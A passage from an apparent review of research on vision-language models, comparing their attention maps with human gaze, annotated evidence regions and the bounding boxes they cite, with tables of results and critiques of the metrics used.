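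The LSTM models best matched where people looked, but they spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, while people's gaze covered only 18 to 26. The transformer models came closer to that narrow focus, concentrating their attention on the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches, but they matched the locations of people's gaze less well.

A nearly uniform map can score well on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the patches' weights. If attention were exactly uniform, every patch would have a weight of 0.0051. An LSTM model could give the patches that people preferred 0.0052 and the others 0.0050, and rank them perfectly while hardly favouring any of them. Some other metrics can also give nearly uniform maps high scores. Normalised scanpath saliency, for instance, divides by the map's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences.

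Christian and colleagues checked the result with histogram intersection, which adds up the attention that two maps share and so takes account of the amounts. The LSTM models still scored higher, although with the convolutional encoder on the Social task their lead was smaller than on any other metric. The researchers suggest that diffuse maps may have an advantage because people explore a photograph before they decide what to say about it. A model receives all 196 patches at once and has no need to explore, but attention spread over the whole picture happens to cover the places where people searched.

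People also changed where they looked when the task changed, and none of the four small models matched the size of this change. The average human maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.658. The correlation was about 0.75 for the LSTM models, whose attention shifted less than people's did, and about 0.35 for the transformer models, whose attention shifted more. Which kind of decoder seems more human depends on the property a researcher reports.

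These findings may not carry over to visual question answering. A caption can mention several things, and the researchers averaged attention over all its words. Someone describing a tennis match will probably look at the player, the racket and the crowd, and a captioning model's attention can match that gaze by covering all three. This match doesn't show that the model would attend to the floor if asked about the playing surface.

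The scores for Molmo and Qwen also describe only the head in each model that agreed best with gaze on the task. Other heads may attend quite differently. *Gaze Heads* (2026) found that only 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to the region the model is currently describing and shift to a new region when the description does. An average over all the heads would give these 100 less than a tenth of the weight.

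### Asking a model where people would look

Some studies ask a model to predict where people would look instead of measuring the model's own attention. A model could predict gaze well because it has learned that people look at faces, even if its own answers rely on something else.

Wang and Vallejo tested GPT-4o on 33 scenes, including streets, corridors and parks. Ten students looked at each scene for ten seconds while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The researchers asked GPT-4o for 20 to 25 weighted points, blurred the points into a map, and compared it with the students' average gaze. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.515 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across scenes. The AUC was 0.806.

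Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o can broadly identify the regions people look at. Their conclusion would be stronger if they had compared GPT-4o with a map that always highlights the centre of the image. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map of this kind had an AUC of 0.78. The photographs and scoring were different, but GPT-4o's AUC of 0.806 need not require much understanding of a scene. The prompt also told GPT-4o to favour the centre slightly and to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable text. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the researchers already knew about gaze.

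*UIGaze* (Song, Lee and Seo, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and far more data, using 1,980 pictures of websites, desktop programs, phone screens and posters, with gaze from 62 people. After seven seconds of viewing, the correlation with gaze was 0.408 for GPT-5.4, 0.344 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.144 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Gemini Pro model had scored highest in Wang and Vallejo's comparison, with 0.571, so a model's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another. A model may also score low because it is bad at writing down coordinates, even if it has a reasonable idea of what attracts people.

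Agreement rose with viewing time. GPT-5.4's correlation with gaze was 0.217 for the first second of viewing and 0.408 for all seven seconds. Song and colleagues infer that the models predict deliberate exploration better than the first glance. That is plausible, but a seven-second gaze map also contains more fixations and so less noise, which would raise the correlation on its own.

UI-TARS 1.5, a model built to operate software by clicking and typing, came last with 0.086, which suggests that locating a button and predicting whether people will look at it are different skills.

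### Searching and viewing freely

Zhang compared two kinds of map, one of the points a model stated and one of its attention weights, with the same human gaze data. The study used two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object, such as a bottle, and another ten had viewed them freely to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to point to the places they would examine.

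When told to search, the models matched the searchers better than the free viewers, and when told to memorise the scene, they matched the free viewers better. A model that only picked out the parts of a photograph people find interesting should have matched both groups about equally well under either instruction. In the table, "same" is the correlation with people who had the model's task, and "other" is the correlation with people who had the other task. The free-viewing rows use the photographs in which the object was absent.

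| Model and task | Points, same | Points, other | Attention, same | Attention, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, search, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, search, object present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, search, object absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
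| Gemma, free viewing | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The highest scores are the least surprising, because when a bottle is visible, people look at it and the model only has to recognise it and point to it. Photographs without the object are a stricter test, because the model has to judge where a bottle would probably be. On these photographs, Qwen's points had a correlation of 0.45 with the searchers' gaze, compared with 0.54 for a model trained directly on human gaze and 0.30 for DeepGaze II, which learned from gaze during free viewing.

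However, the models searched differently from people. Qwen's answers often stated that the object was absent and then listed places where it might have been. The order of its points barely matched the order in which people looked. People tended to look near the centre in both tasks, whereas the models' points tended to fall there only in free viewing.

Zhang measured the attention weight from the object's name in the prompt to each part of the image. For free viewing, Zhang used the word "remember" instead. Zhang then subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt and removed two corners that acted as attention sinks. The crossover appeared again, but agreement was lower in every row. Qwen's largest drop was in searches for an absent object, from 0.45 to 0.21, and Gemma's was in free viewing, from 0.42 to 0.13.

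This doesn't prove that attention matches human gaze less closely than the stated points do. The weights came from a single word while the model was processing the instruction, and the model may have selected the points later. But Zhang also chose the layers for their agreement with gaze on 54 other photographs, which favored attention, and Gemma's correlation in free viewing was still only 0.13.

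### Why the results conflict

Zhang's study separates two of the causes. With the same model and photographs, changing the human task lowered a correlation from 0.73 to 0.15. Switching from points to attention weights lowered another from 0.45 to 0.21. The studies differ in both the human task and the type of model map. Participants in VQA-HAT marked what someone else would need to answer a question, while those in the other studies described images, searched them or simply looked at them. The models' maps included small regions found by a search, single attention heads and written lists of points.

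The scoring matters about as much. Christian and colleagues compared Molmo with one person at a time, while the other gaze studies used maps that combined many people's gaze. If individual differences are unrelated, Molmo's correlation of 0.234 with one person would rise to about 0.44 with the average of the 22 people who did the Describe task. That is close to the 0.42 and 0.48 for the stated points in Zhang's free-viewing task, although the raw figures are far apart.

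So the negative result on VQA-HAT and the high scores elsewhere don't directly contradict each other. A better comparison, which none of these studies makes in full, would take several maps from one model while it answers questions, score them all against both sharpened regions and gaze, and include a centre map and a human ceiling.

### What closed models leave unknown

Researchers can extract attention weights only from models they can run themselves. LLaVA, Molmo, Gemma and the Qwen models whose attention is reported above are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the numbers that make up the trained network. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini are closed, and anyone who sends them an image and a question receives only text. Without the attention weights and gradients, outside researchers cannot use the head selection of Christian and colleagues or the mask search of Xing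 and colleagues. They can still cover parts of an image and see whether the answer changes, but this gives a rough attribution map and does not measure attention.

The findings on internal attention concern open-weight models, and extending them to closed ones would be a guess, because even open models of similar size can differ widely. On the same task, after correction for centre bias, Molmo reached 89% of the ceiling and Qwen3.5 reached 32%.

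Asking a closed model where people look does not show whether its own attention matches human gaze. In Zhang's free-viewing task, the points stated by Qwen and Gemma agreed with gaze to a similar extent (0.48 and 0.42), but Qwen's attention maps scored 0.42 and Gemma's only 0.13.

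## Can a model attend to the right region and still answer wrongly?

A multimodal language model can put extra weight on the right part of an image and still give a wrong answer. Two teams found this pattern in averages over large datasets, and a third team's figures imply it for individual questions. The cause is harder to establish, because the attention map can look the same whether the model encoded too little detail to read what is there or encoded the detail and failed to use it.

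### Small text in photographs

When asked about a word in a photograph, BLIP-2 answered "ama" instead of "moma". Errors like this led Zhang and colleagues to suspect that the model had found the word but could not read it correctly. They tested this on TextVQA, because a model can guess an object's type from the rest of a scene more easily than it can guess written text.

They divided the questions by the share of the image that the box around the answer covered. Small boxes covered less than 0.5% (773 questions), medium boxes from 0.5% to just under 5% (2,411 questions) and large boxes 5% or more (1,186 questions). Each model answered from the photograph alone, then again with an added crop. The crop was the smallest square containing the answer's box, enlarged to the model's input size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

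| Model | Small | Small, with crop | Medium | Medium, with crop | Large | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 19.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 61.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Every model did worse on small text than on medium text, and the crop helped most where the text was smallest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. However, the crop both enlarges the text and removes most of the other writing in the picture, so the model no longer has to choose between words. With the crop, four of the five models did better on small text than on large text. Enlargement alone would not obviously produce that result, although the questions in the two groups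 may also differ in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models had located the text. They computed relative attention by dividing each question's attention map by the map for a generic instruction. From this they calculated the attention ratio, which exceeds 1 when the box around the answer receives more relative attention than an average box of the same size. They did this for the four models in the table other than GPT-4o, which is closed. The average ratio was above 1 in most layers and was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They conclude that the models locate the text but fail to read it.

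A ratio above 1 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the comparison boxes can fall anywhere in the photograph, including on blank walls and sky. Suppose writing covers a tenth of the picture and a model spreads all its attention evenly over the writing. The answer's box would have a ratio of about 10, even though the model hadn't picked out the right word. Relative attention removes some of this effect, because asking for a general description also draws the model's attention to prominent writing. A stricter test would compare the answer's box only with boxes around other words.

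### Cropping with the model's own map

If the map does mark the answer, a program should be able to use it to make a useful crop without a human annotator. Zhang and colleagues slid windows of several sizes over the map and found where each window had the highest total weight. They then chose the window whose total most exceeded those at neighbouring positions, and gave the model that crop along with the full photograph.

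On TextVQA, using relative attention to choose the crop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2%, and gradient-weighted attention raised it to 56.1%. With the same two methods, InstructBLIP's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 45.4% and 45.7%. Pixel gradients helped less, raising accuracy to 51.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 42.2% for InstructBLIP. Separate vision programs (SAM, YOLO and CLIP) helped least, and the best of them reached 49.4% with LLaVA-1.5 and 39.6% with InstructBLIP.

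Averaged over the three size groups, crops based on annotated boxes added about 17 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 28 for InstructBLIP. The automatic crops based on attention recovered a little under half of that gain in both models. A crop in the wrong place would rarely help, so the attention maps must have highlighted the right region for a good number of the questions that the models would otherwise have got wrong, though not necessarily for most of them.

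The gains were larger on V*, a test with 191 questions about small details in high-resolution images. Relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy there from 42.4% to 47.6% with a single map of the whole image, and to 62.3% with the image divided into blocks and a separate map for each block. Accuracy on datasets with mostly large objects stayed about the same. Questions about counting or about relations between objects improved less, which makes sense because the method can enlarge only one region.

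### Attention to the evidence, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in newer models. They used Visual CoT, a set of questions where people had marked the part of the image that supports each answer. For each layer, they compared the average attention to image tokens in the marked parts with that to other image tokens, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, the tokens in the marked parts received much more attention whether the answer was right or wrong. They call this pattern "seeing but not believing".

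In one of their examples, the model refused to answer although the evidence was visible. In others, it named something that was not in the image or gave only part of the answer.

Attention marks the evidence much better in some layers than in others. The next table gives the AUROC in percent (chance is 50), averaged over four datasets of text in photographs, documents, infographics and receipts. The last column uses the best layers, which the researchers chose using about 100 labelled examples.

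| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 75.9 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA 13B | 76.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.5 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 57.0 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.8 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's attention appears to barely favour the evidence when averaged over all layers, but the chosen layers suggest that it usually finds the evidence. The second-half figures, which do not rely on labelled evidence to pick the layers, are all well above chance. Most of the area around an answer on a receipt or document page is also text, so a general tendency to attend to text explains less here than it might in TextVQA. But these AUROC figures combine right and wrong answers, so they do not show how precisely attention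 marks the evidence when a model is wrong.

### Highlighting the evidence

Liu and colleagues also used the maps to change the image. They averaged the attention in the chosen layers, filtered and smoothed the result, and darkened the parts of the picture that had received little attention:

new pixel = (α + (1 − α)·e) × old pixel

Here e is the smoothed attention at that pixel, and α was 0.5. A pixel with the highest attention (e = 1) is unchanged, and one with no attention loses half its brightness. The model then answered from the altered image.

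This raised exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Just telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence raised it by about 0.1 points.

The researchers could not extract attention reliably from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, so they used Qwen2.5-VL to produce the highlighted images for these models. The largest gain, 11.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, therefore came from highlighting based on Qwen2.5-VL's attention. Before highlighting, LLaVA-NeXT scored 38.5% on exact match, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. The gain shows that LLaVA-NeXT could use a hint from a stronger model, but it is not evidence that LLaVA-NeXT had found the region itself.

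The overall result does not depend on this substitution. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which did not need a substitute, gained 5.5 points on average, compared with 5.8 for the other four. The labelled examples are a smaller concern. In a separate test, exact match fell by 2.4 points when the researchers skipped layer selection.

Darkening the surroundings adds no detail to the evidence, so some of the corrected answers must originally have been wrong for a reason other than low image resolution.

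### Detail lost in encoding

A model usually shrinks a photograph before processing it. LLaVA-1.5 receives an image of 336 by 336 pixels, which its encoder divides into patches 14 pixels wide. A line of text that covers 0.5% of this image might be 56 pixels wide and 10 high, so a whole word may fit into four patches. The tokens for those patches could encode the presence of writing but not which letters it contains. In that case, the model couldn't read the text from those tokens even if it attended to the right region.

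The results for small text fit this explanation, but in *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) question how much of a crop's benefit comes from added detail. They cropped the annotated region from both the high-resolution original and the shrunken copy the model had already received, enlarged the crops to the same size, and added each to the input in turn. On V*, both crops helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B a great deal, and the sharper one was only 0.5 points better, a difference of one question in 191. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and settings, the blurrier crop gave a median of 85% of the sharper crop's gain. A crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image added at most 1.6 points on V*.

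The pixels that the model received were therefore often good enough, but the model may still have encoded them poorly. An enlarged crop spreads the same pixels over more patches, so the encoder may capture details that it missed the first time. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the region's existing tokens to the input, without re-encoding the image. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions from Visual Genome, a dataset of everyday photographs, rose by 12.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole image.

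The researchers then only raised the attention scores of the region's tokens, without adding anything to the input. Here are the changes in accuracy on V*, in points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different limits on the number of image tokens.

| Image tokens | Accuracy before | Copy the region's tokens | Copy whole-image tokens | Raise attention to the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.8% | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
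| 1,024 | 70.7% | +4.7 | +1.6 | +6.3 |
| 2,048 | 68.6% | +4.2 | +1.0 | +5.8 |
| Up to 16,384 | 79.1% | +3.7 | −1.0 | +4.2 |

For some questions, then, the model had encoded the necessary information but gave it too little weight. Lost detail still matters, especially when there are few tokens. At 576 tokens, raising attention added only 2.6 points, whereas a well-tuned version of Zhang and colleagues' automatic cropping raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.9% in a very similar set-up. Most of the gain from cropping apparently required encoding the region again.

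### Prior knowledge that overrides the image

A model may also answer from what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things with one unfamiliar feature, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked five closed models neutral questions about the number of stripes, circles or other elements. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all since superseded.

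All five models counted correctly on every unaltered picture, but on only 17.6% of altered shoe logos and 0.4% of altered car logos. Across all seven kinds of picture in the study, which included animals with an extra leg and flags with an extra stripe, average accuracy was 17.1%. In 75.7% of cases, the models gave the answer that would normally be correct. Poor counting alone should have produced more scattered errors. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which also suggests that the models were recalling facts about the subject.

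Vo and colleagues' altered logos are evidence that a model's expectations can decide its answer even when the image contradicts them. They do not show that the models attended to the right place, because the study reports no attention maps for these pictures. Liu and colleagues' example of a model linking "logitech" with "nano receiver" may be a case where expectation decided the answer despite attention to the evidence, but it is a single example.

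Lost detail could also explain some of the logo errors, since a logo on a car takes up less of the picture than one on a shoe. For the animal errors, there is evidence against this explanation. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only the image encoder's output, and it reached 95.3% on the leg-counting task, so the output contained information about the extra leg. The five tested models are closed, so the probe must have used encoders from other models, and the result may not apply exactly to the tested ones.

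Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of habitual answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background prompts the habitual answer. The expectation can also come from a pattern in the image itself, rather than from knowledge of the world. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed an invented pattern, except in one cell. Accuracy on that cell was 22.4%, and more than half of the wrong counts matched the surrounding pattern.

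### Failure in later reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to go wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs. The photographs in each pair differ by one to five changes, each of which removes, moves or recolours an object. A model can't easily guess these changes from general knowledge, so prior knowledge should matter less here than with the logos.

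Lv and colleagues compared attention maps with the models' written explanations and distinguished two kinds of failure. In *perceptual blindness*, the model gives the changed region almost no attention and guesses. In *perception-reasoning dissociation*, the attention map covers the changed region, but the model describes the region wrongly. Dissociation is the relevant failure here, and the attention evidence for it consists of illustrative examples.

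The benchmark scores are less direct evidence. GLM-4.5V, the strongest model overall, detected that a pair differed 92.5% of the time, but scored 58.3% for reasoning that matched the visual evidence. Lv and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that models perceive more than their reasoning reflects. However, every pair in this part of the benchmark contained differences, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100% on detection. Naming the changed objects is a better test of perception, and GLM-4.5V scored 69.6 on a combined measure of precision and recall for that task. This is about 11 points above its reasoning score, though the two measures are not on quite the same scale.

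Two findings suggest where a model's reasoning might fail. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image fell steadily as the model wrote its reasoning. This could explain how a model loses track of evidence it attended to at first, although Lv and colleagues use it to explain blindness. They also asked models separately whether two photographs were the same and whether they were different. The model's internal states for the two answers diverged more in the deep layers when the answers contradicted each other than when they were consistent. These contradictions seem to arise late in the network, after the image encoder has finished.

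### Steering attention to separate the causes

Directing more attention to the evidence should correct the answer if the model merely gives it too little weight, but should change very little if the detail is missing. InCue, the method Wu and colleagues propose, makes this comparison possible.

The method starts with one map of the model's attention and another of how much its uncertainty about the answer would change if each image token changed slightly. It multiplies the two maps, so a patch scores highly only if it has high values in both, and gives extra weight to the highest-scoring quarter of the image. It then adjusts the image tokens in six small steps to shift more of the model's attention to the high-scoring patches, without adding pixels or tokens.

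With 1,024 image tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 70.7% to 75.4%. Steering attention towards the annotated box itself gave 77.0%, so the model still got 23% of the questions wrong even when its attention was steered towards the evidence. In a similar test with 576 tokens, scrambling the positions in the target removed the gain, so the improvement came from steering towards the right place and not just from disturbing the tokens.

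Wu and colleagues show eight examples in detail, seven of them failures. For each example, they report the change in attention inside the annotated box and the change in the margin, which is the correct option's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option.

- In one failure the target was extremely small. Attention concentrated on it, but the margin hardly moved, as one would expect if the tokens no longer held the detail. Wu and colleagues say that this happens mainly when there are few image tokens.
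- In two others, the model kept to what is usual. It assumed that a fire hydrant was red and a tablecloth white.
- In the remaining four, the model began with a confident wrong answer. The margin moved towards the correct option, by as much as 2.09 in one case, but six steps were not enough to reverse the answer.

The most useful part of this analysis is how the margin changes as attention to the evidence tokens increases. A rising margin suggests that the tokens contain information relevant to the right answer, while a flat one suggests that they don't. Prior knowledge is harder to separate from a confident error, since a strong expectation can be one reason a model is confident. A model might also say "red" because it could not detect the hydrant's colour and defaulted to the most likely guess.

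Eight examples are too few to show how common each failure is. They also don't cover errors in written reasoning, because the models in this test chose an option letter without writing an explanation.

### Errors that go with misplaced attention

Other studies found that attention is better placed when models answer correctly. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (2025) found that, on questions about where one object is relative to another, correct answers went with attention that matched the objects' actual locations. Such questions may depend more on location than reading does. A model must find both a cup and a plate to say whether one is left of the other, but it only has to find a single word before reading it.

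Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis*, gave models 2 to 20 images and a question whose answer was in only one of them. They recorded which image received the most attention in the last layers. "Attention on the right image" in the table is the percentage of *correct* answers for which the right image received the most attention.

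| Model | Attention on the right image, hard tasks | Answers correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.2 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| InternVL2 8B | 72.8 | 74.6 |

The model with the best-placed attention also answered best, which suggests a link between the two. The evidence is weak because there were only three models, and the attention figures are the highest that Wang and colleagues obtained from several ways of combining layers. They calculated the figures only for correct answers, so the results do not show where attention went when the models were wrong. The results do show that a model can answer correctly while attending most to the wrong image, as InternVL2 did for more than a quarter of its correct answers on the hard tasks.

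The link did not hold in one of Wang and colleagues' easier tasks, in which InternVL2 had to find a piece of text hidden in one of many images. The model easily located the right image but often gave the wrong answer. They suggest that it could not read all the digits, either because of how it divides images into patches or because its encoder reads text poorly.

### From attention to perception

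High attention to a patch shows that its token matched the attention query at that point in the network. The question about the "moma" photograph requires a word as its answer, so a token could match well because it represents the presence of writing, even if it does not represent the letters. Attention sinks also show that a token can receive a high weight without contributing anything useful.

To show that a model has perceived a detail, we therefore have to test what the token contains. A probe can show that the information is present in the encoder's output, as it did for the animals' legs, but not that the language model can extract it. Replacing tokens after steering can provide evidence that it does. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, run with 1,024 image tokens, and then replaced the evidence tokens with an average of the others. There were fewer than six evidence tokens per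 image on average, yet accuracy on V* fell from 75.4% to 44.5%. Replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere changed no correct answer to a wrong one. For many of the questions the model got right, the evidence tokens must therefore have held something it could use. The test can't show this for the questions it got wrong.

Averages over a dataset can also hide misplaced attention. Suppose the attention ratio is 0.5 for 60% of a model's wrong answers and 3 for the other 40%. The average is 1.5, which suggests that the model attends to the right region, even though the evidence received below-average attention in most of the errors.

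For each of the 191 V* questions, Wu and colleagues found the quarter of the image that received the most attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 576 image tokens, this area contained the centres of all the annotated objects for 78.5% of the questions, compared with 28.2% for a randomly placed area. It therefore missed at least one object in about 41 questions. The model got about 74 questions wrong. Even if every miss led to an error, about 33 errors remain in which the most attended quarter contained the evidence. Misplaced attention could account for up to 41 of the 74 errors, more than half.

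A quarter of the image is a generous definition of the right region. The annotated boxes received about 14 times the attention that an even spread would have given them, so by most measures of agreement the model was attending to the evidence. But this was still only 2.4% of its attention to the image. Some of the 33 errors may therefore have occurred because the model paid too little attention to the right place, which would explain why increasing that attention corrected some answers.

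## Does a model's attention match the regions it cites?

Many vision-language models can also state where the evidence for an answer is. For example, a model might answer "clay" and draw a box around the floor. It generates the box in the same way as the answer, and its attention may have been elsewhere in the image when it generated "clay", though a user will probably take the box as a record of what the model used. Few studies have measured how closely attention matches the cited regions, and their results suggest that it matches them only loosely.

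### Boxes, points and named objects

A model that cites a box usually writes its coordinates as text. In one example from *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask for the colour of a plate held by a woman beside a man. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who proposed InCue.) Their reference answer gives the position of the man, then the woman, then the plate, at (0.530, 0.523, 0.268, 0.173). These numbers are the left edge, top edge, width and height as fractions of the image, so the plate runs from 53% to about 80% of the way across. Other models write the pixel positions of two corners.

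Some models output a single point instead. A point can pick out an object, but it does not show how much of the object matters. Other models only name objects in their reasoning, and a separate grounding model has to locate them in the image.

The model generates coordinates as it does any other text, one token at a time from probabilities, and no step copies a box from an attention map. If a user asks for a box only after the model has answered "white", the attention that produced "white" came before the first coordinate, and the box may result from a new search for something white.

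A box can even conflict with the sentence beside it. *GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which a model wrote that a photograph contained six zebras, then listed seven boxes, the correct number. In its next paragraph, the model wrote that the coordinates covered every zebra, without mentioning the discrepancy.

### Comparing citation, attention and evidence

A full comparison needs the region the model cites, the region it attends to, and the region annotators marked as evidence. Suppose the question is "What type is the surface?", the model answers "clay", and the annotated evidence is the floor. The three regions can match or differ in five ways.

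| Model cites | Model attends to | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | The answer probably came from the floor, although a guess could produce the same pattern |
| Floor | Racket | The model may have inferred the surface from the racket, then cited the place where surfaces are normally visible |
| Player | Floor | The model may have found the evidence and written the wrong coordinates |
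| Racket | Racket | The model may have used a shortcut, or the annotators may have left out a useful clue |
| Player | Empty corner | The model may have guessed, or an attention sink may dominate the map |

In real cases, the attended and cited regions can overlap only partly. A box around the whole court would match almost any attention map. Whether the answer is correct also matters. If the model cites the floor and attends to it but answers "grass", it has probably found the evidence and misread it.

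### Right answers with wrong boxes

Wu and colleagues compared answers and cited boxes with annotations, without measuring attention. They gave 12 models 994 questions and counted a box as right if its IoU with the annotated box was above 0.5. They then calculated

consistency = N(both right) / [N(both right) + N(only answer right) + N(only box right)]

If a model got both the answer and the box right on 40 questions, only the answer right on 30 and only the box right on 10, its consistency would be 40/80, or 50%. Questions with both wrong do not count. The measure therefore excludes cases where a model mistakenly boxes the man's plate and gives that plate's colour, even though its answer and box agree.

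Wu and colleagues interpret low consistency as a gap between what models perceive and how they reason, but consistency also falls when a model writes inaccurate boxes. If a model's answers are right with probability a and its boxes with probability g, and the two are independent, its consistency is ag / (a + g − ag). The last column below averages this formula's results over the benchmark's three question types. In all rows the model answered before giving its box, and all figures are percentages.

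| Model | Answer right | Box right | Consistency | Consistency if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 75.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 67.0 | 47.2 | 42.2 | 38 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 65.2 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.1 | 64.3 | 56.8 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 74.8 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 34 |

The last two columns are close, so most of the variation in consistency comes from how often the boxes are right. This is also why the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is less consistent than the 7-billion one. A right answer is only slightly more likely to come with a right box than it would be by chance. The link is clearer for questions that ask what an object is, probably because recognising the right object helps with both the answer and the box. On these questions, the smaller Qwen model had a consistency of 59.1%, compared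 with the roughly 44% expected if answers and boxes were unrelated.

Whether a model is asked for the box or the answer first affects the accuracy of both. When Wu and colleagues asked for the box first, the smaller Qwen model's box accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.6%, but its answer accuracy fell from 73.1% to 52.0%. The larger model's answer accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.6%. Since it had answered most of the same questions correctly before, it probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

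### Boxes written during reasoning

Fan and colleagues used only 20 questions to train two small models to include boxes in their written reasoning. They rewarded a correct answer, the right format and at least one valid set of coordinates. For counting questions, they could also reward the right number of boxes. The reward did not depend on where the boxes were.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's boxes nevertheless matched the annotated evidence regions more closely. Their average IoU with those regions on three datasets was 0.325, 0.447 and 0.485, compared with 0.122, 0.113 and 0.269 for the untrained model with the same prompt.

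To test whether a model's boxes matched its reasoning, Fan and colleagues drew the boxes on one copy of the image and the same number of random boxes on another. GPT-4o then read the reasoning, with the coordinates hidden, and chose the copy that matched it better. It picked the model's boxes more often for the trained models than for the untrained or conventionally fine-tuned ones, but less often than it picked the correct boxes for 20 human-written pieces of reasoning. Using boxes around other objects in the same image would make the test harder, since many random boxes will contain only background.

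The team also checked whether writing a box affects later attention. They took 100 of the trained Qwen model's responses, deleted the boxes from the first part of the reasoning, and had the model write the rest again. Over the next 50 tokens, its average attention to the image was lower than in the original responses, so writing boxes seems to keep some attention on the image. But this measurement covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the extra attention went inside the boxes. Attention might also differ because deleting the coordinates can leave broken sentences, or because the two continuations contain different words.

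### Attention to the things that words describe

A model's attention can also be compared with the image regions that show the objects and properties in a description. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) marked the regions that show 3,011 concepts in 1,000 images, including colours, textures, objects, actions and spatial relations. For each image, they built a caption from the annotated concepts and ran 26 open-weight models on it. They then compared each model's attention from the word for a concept, such as "belt", with the region marked for that concept.

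They used two measures. The pointing game checks whether the brightest spot on the attention map lies inside the marked region. Average precision (AP) selects more and more of the map, starting from the brightest part, and averages the share of the selected area that lies inside the region. The best pointing score was 38.7%, so even that model's brightest spot was usually outside the marked region. The best AP was 31.2%. Random maps scored 5.7% on the pointing game and 5.8% on AP. Attention matched objects much better (best AP 36.9%) than textures, materials and shapes (19.3%).

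These scores partly reflect the method. The researchers used attention because it matched the regions better than the other kinds of map they tried, which favours agreement. Some of the regions, especially for colours and edges, came from the attention maps of other multimodal models. Three models, one of which had also supplied attention maps, voted on whether to accept these regions, and people agreed with 82.6% of a sample of the decisions. The researchers also supplied the caption that each model processed, so the concepts did not come from text the model had generated.

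*VIGOR* also has the most direct evidence that citing regions and attending to them are separate skills. It tested three models with extra training in grounding, which teaches a model to output locations. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an AP of 27.7%, up from 27.5% for the original. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model each scored 28.6%, up from 28.4%. The training barely changed the attention that *VIGOR* measures, even if it improved the locations these models wrote.

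### Rewarding a model for attending to what it mentions

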